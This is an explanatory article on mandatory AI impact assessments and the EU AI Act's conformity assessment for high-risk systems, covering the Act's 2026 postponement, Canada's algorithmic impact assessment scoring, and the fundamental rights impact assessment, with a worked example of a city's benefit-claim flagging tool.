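# Mandatory AI impact assessments and the EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems

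## What impact assessment and conformity assessment are

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of whom an AI system may harm, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. It is done before the system comes into use. Impact assessment began in American environmental policy. A conformity assessment, which has its origins in European product safety, is the procedure for showing whether a system meets its legal requirements. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689, or "the AI Act") requires a conformity assessment of every system it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. It also requires an impact assessment from some of the organisations that use such systems.

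### A road and a lift

Suppose a highway agency wants to build a road through a valley. Before deciding, it studies how many households will hear the traffic, which wetlands the embankment will cut off, and whether another route would do less damage. The study is an open-ended inquiry into what effects the road will have and on whom. The agency does most of it alone because it knows the plan, but it usually has to publish a draft and take comments from residents. The study has no pass mark. If the agency finds that the road would do serious damage, it must explain how it will reduce the damage and account for its decision, but in many legal systems it may still build the road.

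Conformity assessment checks a lift against requirements listed in EU law. For example, the lift must have devices that keep the car from falling freely if the power or a component fails. The installer uses drawings, calculations and tests to show that the lift meets the requirements, and an independent body takes part in the checking. If the safety gear does not hold the car, the installer may not put the lift into service until the fault is fixed, however convenient the lift would be.

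The same division applies to AI. A company that sells CV-sorting software can test its accuracy and document its training data, but it knows little about who will apply to a particular employer or whether a recruiter will ever overrule the ranking. The employer knows those things but cannot inspect the software. A tool can therefore meet every legal requirement and still do harm in an office where nobody reads the applications it ranks low. Even a careful study by the employer is of little use if the seller's accuracy figures are wrong.

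The two instruments overlap. The AI Act requires a risk management system, in which the developer identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so part of a conformity assessment is checking that the developer has done something close to an impact study. Both also treat risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, the definition given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. They differ most in what follows a bad result, since a bad impact assessment creates a duty to respond, while a system that fails its conformity assessment is excluded from the market.

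### From environmental law to algorithms

The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed on 1 January 1970, requires a federal agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects to write a detailed statement of those effects and of the alternatives. The duty is procedural. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency that fully describes a harm may still cause it. The case for this seemingly weak rule is that officials will often choose a less damaging plan if they must put the damage in writing and opponents can sue them over omissions.

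The European Community adopted its own environmental version in 1985. Privacy regulators in Canada, New Zealand and Australia took up the idea in the 1990s, and a 2002 US statute required federal agencies to assess privacy before buying or building systems that handle personal information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This requirement has more force than the original American environmental assessment, because an organisation that cannot reduce the risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing.

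Impact assessment then spread to algorithms. In 2018 researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems before using them, and in 2019 Canada's government issued a directive that made such assessments compulsory for federal departments. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), mainly from public bodies and from private firms that provide public services. An organisation may reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in its FRIA, which reflects the FRIA's origins in privacy law.

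### From product safety to the CE mark

European conformity assessment grew out of efforts to remove trade barriers created by national safety rules. The Community first tried to replace those rules by writing detailed technical specifications into law, product by product, but agreement took years and the specifications quickly became outdated. In 1985 the member states' governments decided that legislation would set only the essential requirements, such as that a lift car must not fall, and that European standards bodies would work out the engineering. Standards written at the European Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal are called harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may choose another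 technical solution but must then prove that it meets the requirements.

The visible end of the process is the CE mark, which a manufacturer puts on a product to declare that it complies with the EU rules that apply to it. The mark is not a seal of quality or an official approval, though shoppers sometimes take it for one. For many products, nobody outside the manufacturer has checked that the declaration is true.

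In 2008 the EU gathered its scattered rules into the New Legislative Framework. One part, Regulation 765/2008, covers the accreditation of assessment bodies and the general principles of the CE mark. Another, Decision 768/2008, provides standard definitions and a set of procedures called modules, lettered A to H. Legislators choose among the modules according to the product and its dangers. In Module A the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In Module B an outside body examines a specimen of the product, and in Module H it audits the manufacturer's whole quality system.

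The AI Act belongs to this family of laws. Niestadt (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Act's legal basis is Article 114, the treaty article on the single market, which the EU also used for the 2026 amendment. The Act defines conformity assessment as showing whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and the CE mark as the provider's indication that it does.

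The subject matter is new. The requirements address the risks of bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, according to the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Engineers can load a lift car and see whether the safety gear stops it, but they have no equivalent test for whether a hiring tool respects the right to non-discrimination, because the answer depends partly on legal judgment and partly on how an employer uses the tool.

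### Levels of risk and the actors in the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since this month, apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Systems at the next level are high-risk because of the product they belong to (Annex I of the Act) or because of their use (Annex III). The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery under Annex I, and credit scoring and CV-sorting under Annex III. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. Chatbot users, for example, must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on most other software.

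General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside these risk tiers. The EU regulates them by their capabilities rather than their use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a since-updated briefing on the timetable. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on these models; the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations.

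Most of the duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a CV-sorter to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a sorter for its own recruiters is both, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service.

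Three kinds of public or publicly designated body oversee them:

- A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. It is often a private testing or certification company.
- A market surveillance authority is the national authority that checks systems already on the market. It can order fixes, withdrawal or fines.
- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The 2026 amendment also put it in charge of many systems built on such a model, where the same company or corporate group makes both, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sectors.

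### The making of the law and its timetable

In October 2020 the leaders of the member states asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were scheduled to start in stages over the next three years.

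On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
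| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on intimate-image and child-abuse generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

### Why legislators postponed the high-risk duties

According to its recitals, the amendment changed the timetable because the harmonised standards were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Providers would have had to interpret broad legal requirements by themselves, at a higher cost than legislators had expected. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

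In the Commission's consultation, business groups asked for a later start, while non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for one. The EU's data protection authorities worried about the effect on fundamental rights while the technology moves quickly, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had also skipped the formal study of effects that normally accompanies its larger proposals because it considered the changes technical, and some stakeholders disagreed. The strongest arguments for delay concern cost and consistency. Standards make compliance easier to prove, but providers can comply with the Act without them and had known the requirements since 2024.

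The Commission had wanted the duties to apply to Annex III systems six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and to Annex I systems after twelve months. The dates now in the law were the latest possible ones under that plan, so confirmation could only have brought the duties forward. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 March 2027, for example, providers of Annex III systems would have had until 1 September of that year. *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, from the digital-policy project CADE, objected that this left businesses with a deadline that could change.

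The Council and the Parliament both rejected the mechanism, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on its negotiating position, gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates. The technology association CCIA Europe also asked for fixed dates, but SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to the standards so that its members would never face duties without them. Under fixed dates, the duties begin even if the standards are late again, unless legislators pass another amendment. The duties also can't begin early if the tools are ready sooner.

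### What the postponement left in force

The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The FRIA is in Section 3, so it is postponed too. Article 43, which sets out the conformity assessment procedures, is in Section 5, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

Conformity assessment does not yet apply to any high-risk system. No system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect, and the requirements an assessor would check a system against are not yet binding. The provider's duty to put its system through the procedure has also been postponed. Providers can still rehearse the procedure, and member states can already designate notified bodies.

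The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before their starting date. Under the amended text, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then may keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. The postponement gave providers of Annex III systems sixteen more months, and providers of Annex I systems twelve, to bring systems to market under this exemption. A significant design change ends the exemption, which matters for software that developers revise often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them.

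## How an impact assessment is carried out, step by step

AI impact assessments follow much the same steps under any law or standard. The organisation first decides whether a system needs an assessment (screening) and what the assessment will cover (scoping). It then describes the system, identifies the people it may affect, estimates how severe and how likely the harms are, chooses safeguards and judges the remaining risk. The process ends with consultation, a decision, publication and later reviews. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a model law for public bodies that use algorithmic decision-making systems, have separate articles on screening, scoping, expert audit, publication and review.

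The steps can vary considerably, as four instruments show. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that turns a federal department's answers about an automated decision system into a score. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and lists what the document must contain, but does not prescribe a method. HUDERIA is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance to accompany its treaty on AI. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a voluntary international standard with guidance for organisations on running and documenting assessments of their AI systems.

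Suppose a Canadian federal department plans to use software that flags applications for a disability benefit. Officers will check the flagged applications more closely before deciding them.

### Screening, scoping and describing the system

Screening requires only a short description of what the system will do and for whom, and it ends in a yes or no, with reasons, on whether a full assessment is needed. Article 35 of the GDPR lists three kinds of processing that always need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA): automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities add their own lists. Under guidance that the EU's authorities agreed in 2017, processing that shows two of nine warning signs, such as scoring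 people or handling data about vulnerable groups, usually needs a DPIA. ISO/IEC 42005 lets each organisation set its own thresholds.

During screening, a team can wrongly conclude that the rules do not apply because its system only supports a human decision. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the policy behind the questionnaire, covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal public service payroll, completed the questionnaire for an AI assistant that helps staff with overdue pay cases, although it wrote in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* that the assistant would automate no decisions.

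Scoping turns that first answer into a work plan that sets out which parts of the system, which groups and which kinds of harm the team will study, over what period, and who will do the work. The most common mistake is to study only the software. The benefits department might measure how often its flags are wrong but never check how long flagged applicants wait for money, or whether officers with heavy caseloads treat a flag as a final decision. Canada's questionnaire fixes most of the scope in advance. A DPIA begins with personal data, so a team can easily overlook harms that have little to do with privacy, even though the law refers to people's rights and freedoms in general. HUDERIA also covers effects on democratic institutions and courts. ISO/IEC 42005 includes both benefits and harms to individuals and society.

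The team needs the developer's technical documents, details of the data and an account of the office's working routine to describe the system. The description should let an outsider follow how an application becomes a decision. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must state who built and configured the system, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it keeps learning in use and what its output means. They must also record whether they considered a process without automation. A DPIA goes further on this point by requiring the organisation to show that its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to the purpose.

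Descriptions of the system are often inadequate because the supplier withholds information or because the team describes the intended use instead of the likely one. ISO/IEC 42005 addresses the second problem by having organisations document foreseeable misuse and system failures.

### People, harms and safeguards

The team can use the description, caseload figures and past complaints to list the groups the system affects and how it affects each one. For the benefits tool, the list would include applicants, officers, carers who depend on the payment, and people who give up on applying because the checks are too burdensome. People with no contact with the project team are the easiest to miss, and the effects on them can be overlooked even when they are on the list. In the pay assistant's assessment, the payroll department named two groups of clients, its own compensation agents and the public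 servants with pay problems. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation says only that the agents would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction. It does not discuss the stress of public servants waiting for correct pay. The department therefore added risk points for something it described as a benefit to staff.

The team estimates the severity and likelihood of each possible harm so that it can rank them. HUDERIA divides this estimate into four parts: how serious the harm is for each person (scale), how many people it reaches (scope), whether they can be restored to their former position (reversibility), and how probable it is. Suppose the benefits tool will delay 10,000 payments by two weeks and cause 50 wrongful refusals that take a year to overturn. The delays affect more people, but each refusal does more serious harm. No formula settles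 which is worse, so the team has to make a moral judgement and give its reasons.

Teams also tend to have little evidence about rare harms, and a good average can hide a high error rate for a small group. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, calls the design of models for assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act, because there is little experience with AI and limited debate about method. Canada's questionnaire uses four-point scales, from little or no impact to very high impact, for subjects such as rights, health and economic interests. In older versions, officials rated the impacts that a decision "will have"; the 2025 wording is "could have", which directs attention to harms that are possible but not expected.

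The ranking then guides the choice of safeguards, each of which should have an owner and a deadline. HUDERIA puts avoiding a harm ahead of reducing it, and both ahead of restoring or compensating people afterwards. A safeguard can easily be ineffective in practice. For example, human review of every flag achieves little if officers have two minutes for each file and face criticism when they disagree with the software.

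The team judges the remaining risk by comparing its original ranking with evidence that the safeguards work. It should then state what could still go wrong and who accepts that risk. Many teams assume that every safeguard will work as planned, and the person who accepts the risk is often the one who wants the project to go ahead. Under the GDPR, an organisation must consult the data protection authority about a remaining high risk. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and may take six more for complex cases.

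### Consultation, decision, publication and review

Consultation is most useful early, when a comment can still change the design, although most lists of steps put it late. The organisation shows a plan or draft to the people affected, then records what they said and what it changed as a result. HUDERIA makes consultation a separate process, in which assessors also reflect on how their own background may limit what they notice. Article 35 is weaker because it requires the organisation to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", though the organisation must take advice from its data protection officer if it has one. Canadian departments must explain why if they do not consult the clients whom the system will affect most. A consultation fails when it reaches only colleagues and industry groups, or when it takes place after the department has signed the contract.

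A named person who has the whole file should decide whether to approve the system, delay it, change it or stop it. Stopping is difficult once money has been spent, so Canada requires a first assessment at the start of the design phase. It requires a second before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the department built.

Departments must publish the final result on the government's open data portal. The GDPR does not oblige organisations to publish a DPIA, and ISO/IEC 42005 leaves the decision to them. A published assessment can still contain little useful information. For example, the payroll department selected "little to no impact" for environmental sustainability and gave "N/A" as its explanation.

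Reviews draw on monitoring data, complaints and news of changes, and should lead to a corrected assessment. A DPIA needs a review at least when the risk changes. Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. Gradual changes, such as officers coming to trust the flags, are harder to catch because no single event prompts a review.

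| | Canada's questionnaire | DPIA | HUDERIA | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding on federal departments | Binding law | Guidance | Voluntary standard |
| Measure of risk | Points and four levels | No fixed scale | Scale, scope, reversibility, probability | The organisation's own scale |
| Views of people affected | Earn points; officials must explain their absence | "Where appropriate" | Separate process | The organisation decides |
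| Who can stop the system | Senior officials or ministers at higher levels | Data protection authority | Depends on national rules | The organisation's own management |
| Publication | Compulsory | Not compulsory | Depends on national rules | The organisation decides |

### Scoring a benefits tool in Canada

The current Canadian questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. A department may deduct 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The score after any deduction, called the current score, is converted to a percentage of the maximum raw score to determine the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and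 Level IV above that.

Suppose the benefits department has a raw score of 92 and a mitigation score of 61. The deduction requires a mitigation score of at least 61.6 (80% of 77), so the department narrowly misses it. Its current score stays at 92, which is 54.4% of 169 and puts the tool at Level III. With one more mitigation point, the department could multiply 92 by 0.85, which would lower the current score to 78.2, or 46.3%, and put the tool at Level II.

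| Case | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 92 | 61 | 92 | 54.4% | III |
| One more mitigation point | 92 | 62 | 78.2 | 46.3% | II |
| Eight fewer risk points | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| One more mitigation point, ten more risk points | 102 | 62 | 86.7 | 51.3% | III |

The level determines the department's duties. In the 2023 version of the directive, which the government has since amended, a human had to make the final decision on each application at Level III. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve the system, staff had to take training courses, and the department needed a plan for keeping the service running if the system failed. None of these requirements applied at Level II. At both levels the department had to consult at least one outside expert, give notice that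 it was using the system, and explain the decision to anyone it refused. Level IV required two experts and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A single mitigation point could therefore exempt the benefits tool from both the human decision and the senior approval.

Officials can gain or lose points without any change in the software. On many mitigation questions, a department earns points for having a documented process, such as one for testing data for bias, and for making it public, regardless of how well the process works. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that earned none of them could still qualify for the deduction with the other 67. Not knowing an answer can also lower the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. If the benefits department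 never investigated a few matters worth eight points in all, its tool would drop to Level II.

Outside review offers some protection against wrong answers to the questions that set a system's impact level. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should check these answers first. If they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But the department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the work, and can reject the recommendations if it gives reasons. Level I systems need no review, so nobody outside the department has to check the answers that placed them at that level.

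Real scores can fall close to that lower boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning tool for managing employment insurance work with a raw score of 30 and no deduction. The maximum was then 126, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so the tool scored 23.8%, which put it at Level I. Three more points would have raised it to 26.2% and Level II, which requires an expert review and a public notice. Under that version, rating an effect as "moderate" instead of "little to no impact" added one point.

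The mitigation deduction does not always change the level. The pay assistant had a raw score of 54 on the same scale. In the first version of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, it earned 37 mitigation points, just above the 36.8 needed for the deduction, which lowered its score to 46, or 36.5% of the maximum. Without the deduction it would have scored 42.9%, which is also Level II.

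### How an assessment can reduce risk

Supporters of impact assessments expect them to work partly because people who must describe a harm in writing may notice it while the design is still easy to change. If the benefits department finds during design that its data underrepresents people with mental illness, it can collect more data or drop the feature. After launch, the same discovery might mean reopening thousands of files.

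A written assessment can also make a reluctant organisation more thorough. A journalist, an advocacy group or an applicant's lawyer can compare a published assessment with what the system does, and ask why the department ignored a harm it had predicted. Officials who expect such questions have a reason to assess the system carefully, but only if the assessment will be published and someone outside has the time and skill to read it.

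An assessment can also give someone grounds to stop a project. A deputy head who must approve a Level III system can refuse, and a junior analyst with doubts can point to a formal finding instead of a personal opinion. The power to stop a project is strongest under the GDPR, which gives it to an outside authority.

*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper on the tool's design, lists informed decisions, legal compliance and public confidence among the merits of impact assessments. It adds that an assessment is evidence of due diligence and can limit an organisation's liability. This gives organisations a reason to take part, but it also encourages them to write assessments that protect themselves rather than disclose serious doubts.

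### The dispute over who chooses the harms

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made that conflict of interest central to *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). A regulator can't carry out the assessment itself, because only the developer knows enough about the system. The developer therefore chooses what to examine, and the pursuit of profit and fear of lawsuits will influence its choices. Selbst expects these pressures to make it difficult to prevent harm early. He is more hopeful that regulators will learn from the documents how companies build and test their systems, which would help them write better rules later.

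*Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, compares AI impact assessments with those for the environment, human rights and privacy. They find the model promising because it connects an account of harms with a way to identify who must remedy them. But they worry that organisations will fall back on self-assessment and narrow technical measures. An error rate is easy to calculate, so assessors can end up treating it as a measure of all harm. It does not capture harms such as a disabled applicant going three months without rent money. If nobody consults applicants, the assessor will judge harm by the error rate.

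Reviews of existing templates suggest that this choice varies a good deal. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023), Bernd Stahl and colleagues found 38 assessment schemes among 181 documents. The schemes shared some features but differed somewhat in content, structure and use, so the same system could receive quite different assessments depending on the template. Stahl and colleagues concluded that the schemes serve best as a stimulus to reflection and discussion, a more modest role than measuring risk.

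A numerical score makes the choices behind it harder to see. In Canada's current questionnaire, questions about data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The Treasury Board Secretariat thus gave slightly more weight to the origin and sensitivity of data than to everything in the impact section, including effects on rights, health and income. There may be good reasons for this, but a reader who sees only "Level II" will not know that this choice was made. The total also does not distinguish a system that could seriously harm a few people from one that has many minor risks.

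Defenders can reply that anyone judging an AI system has to choose which harms count, and that without an assessment officials make the same choices but leave no record of them. Outsiders can criticise the balance between data and impact in Canada's assessment only because Canada publishes the maximum points for each area. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins and colleagues (2021) accept that assessments are social constructions but see this as an opportunity, because no single approach is necessary and careful deliberation can still shape what an assessment covers.

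The Canadian questionnaire has changed. The team that maintains it calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Consultation used to account for 2 of 46 mitigation points, or about 4%, and now accounts for 10 of 77, or 13%. The share is still small, but the increase shows that the government can revise the values built into the score.

This reply is convincing for assessments that the organisation publishes with its reasons. It is much less convincing for a DPIA or an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment that stays in the organisation's files, because outsiders cannot object that a harm is missing from a list they never see.

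## The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, social assistance and access to a court.

Providers must also consider fundamental rights in their risk management, but Mantelero points out that the Act limits this task to risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. He gives the example of a health-screening system that works correctly but produces more false results because it depends on poor diagnostic equipment. A clinic using the system is more likely to discover that risk than the provider.

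### Who must carry out a FRIA

Public bodies must carry out a FRIA for nearly every Annex III system they use, and so must private organisations that provide public services. The Act's recitals give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. Other companies must carry out a FRIA only when they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

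A public water company does not need a FRIA for AI that controls the safety of its supply network, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. A public hospital also does not need one for AI in a surgical robot, because the duty does not cover products under Annex I.

Most private employers also fall outside Article 27. A private bank needs a FRIA for the system that scores its loan applicants, but not for the CV-sorter that ranks its job applicants. A city council that buys the same CV-sorter needs a FRIA for it. The provider's conformity assessment, discrimination law and often a DPIA give the bank's job applicants some protection, but the AI Act does not require anyone to study how the bank's recruiters will use the ranking.

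The European Parliament had proposed a much wider duty. According to Mantelero, Parliament's version covered all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure, regardless of who used them, but the other institutions pressed for the narrower scope.

### The six required contents

Some online guides list seven required contents, but the official wording, reproduced in *Article 27*, has six:

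- (a) how the deployer will use the system in its own work, in line with the purpose the provider intended
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect in that setting
- (d) which specific harms are likely to affect those people, taking into account the provider's information
- (e) how staff will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions
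- (f) what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain

Points (a), (d) and (e) depend heavily on what the provider discloses. Mantelero considers the Act too vague about this disclosure and would have preferred that it clearly require providers to share their own findings about fundamental rights. If the instructions contain only an average error rate, the deployer must ask for more detail or run its own tests.

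Point (f) concerns the response to harm that has already happened. The Parliament's draft also required a detailed plan for reducing harms in advance and a specific assessment of risks to marginalised and vulnerable people. Mantelero calls the removal of such details a mistaken attempt to lighten the burden on deployers. Deployers must still respect the Charter, so they still need a full assessment but now have less guidance on how to do one.

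### Timing, reuse and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. Two districts that use the same tool for the same benefit could reasonably share much of their work. But the law does not define "similar". Also, an assessment that a provider wrote before it had any customers will contain little about a particular office and its clients.

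The deployer must update the information when it considers that any of the six elements has changed. Article 27 sets no fixed date for a review.

After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and send it the completed template. The deployer does not have to wait for a reply before using the system. Deployers may be exempt from notification when an authority has allowed a system onto the market without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health.

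### The 2026 changes and the draft template

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27. Under the original text, a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the same obligations. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The FRIA's six required elements did not change, so deployers must still write any required content missing from the DPIA.

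Relying on a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) saves work where it overlaps with the fundamental rights impact assessment, as it often will in describing a system and its users. But Mantelero found that DPIAs barely cover rights other than data protection in practice, so deployers who rely on them may overlook those rights.

The amendment also requires the AI Office's questionnaire template to allow such references where relevant. The AI Office has published only a draft of the template. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft appeared on 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers could volunteer until 4 December to test it on one of their own systems. The draft follows the order of the six contents and has an explanatory notice on who needs a FRIA and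 when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an automated online tool.

A common form will make assessments easier to compare and should help small organisations that have no human rights lawyer. But Mantelero warns against reducing a FRIA to a questionnaire. He argues that assessors need to know the case law and the setting, and that software cannot fully replace their judgement.

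### Three methods for carrying out the assessment

Deployers can already use several methods before the final template is available. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out one for EU-funded research projects, with separate questionnaires for researchers and those reviewing their proposals. It is expert advice, not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or an average across rights. Low risks to some rights therefore cannot hide a severe risk to another, whereas they can in Canada's total score.

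The Catalan data protection authority has produced a free desktop program for deployers that rates four indicators of risk for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A 64-page Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments, which suits the 2026 changes. Much of the form deals with data protection questions, such as the legal basis for using data and people's right to correct their records. A team that works through those pages first may have little energy left to assess effects on the right to education or to social assistance.

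The third method concentrates on how an organisation makes its decision. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote it mainly for public authorities. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) divides the work into five phases and requires the assessment to inform the decision to use a system, rather than justify it afterwards. A city could use the guide to decide when to involve its leaders, and Mantelero's separate ratings to show them which right is at greatest risk.

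### A city's tool for flagging benefit claims

Suppose a city pays a subsistence benefit on 20,000 claims and wants a new AI tool that would score every claim once a year and flag 1,000 for investigation. Staff would suspend payment as soon as the tool flagged a claim, and an investigation would take six weeks on average. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. The provider cannot rely on the Act's exception for minor preparatory tasks, because the tool profiles individual people. The city therefore needs a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

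The description of the process already shows a serious problem, because a household could lose six weeks' income before anyone looks at its claim. The city lists the people affected as claimants, partners and children who live on the payment, and people who may stop claiming for fear of an investigation. It gives special attention to the 4,000 claims from disabled people, who may find it harder to attend appointments or send documents on time.

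The provider's instructions give error rates for claimants in general but not for disabled people. The city therefore tests the tool on 2,500 randomly chosen past claims that it had checked thoroughly. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as health records, to look for bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The amendment does not require the city to run such a test, but without one the city could only guess at the risk of discrimination.

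The table multiplies the test results by eight to match the full caseload.

| | Disabled claimants | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims with fraud or serious errors | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 48 | 192 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 304 | 456 | 760 |
| Share of sound claims wrongly flagged | 7.8% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The tool is wrong about 76% of the claims it flags. Disabled people with sound claims are 2.7 times as likely as others to be under suspicion, although fraud and serious errors are equally common in both groups.

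The city gives each right two ratings, first for likelihood and then for severity, on a scale of low, medium, high and very high.

| Right (Charter article) | Harm under the original plan | Original risk | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance (34) | Households lose six weeks' income | Very high, very high | Payment continues unless an investigator finds evidence of a breach and a second officer agrees | Low, very high |
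| Non-discrimination (21) | Disabled people face more wrongful investigations | Very high, high | Provider removes missed appointments and late paperwork from the tool's inputs | Medium, high |
| Privacy and data protection (7 and 8) | Investigators search bank records without good cause | High, medium | Investigators first use documents the city already holds | Medium, medium |
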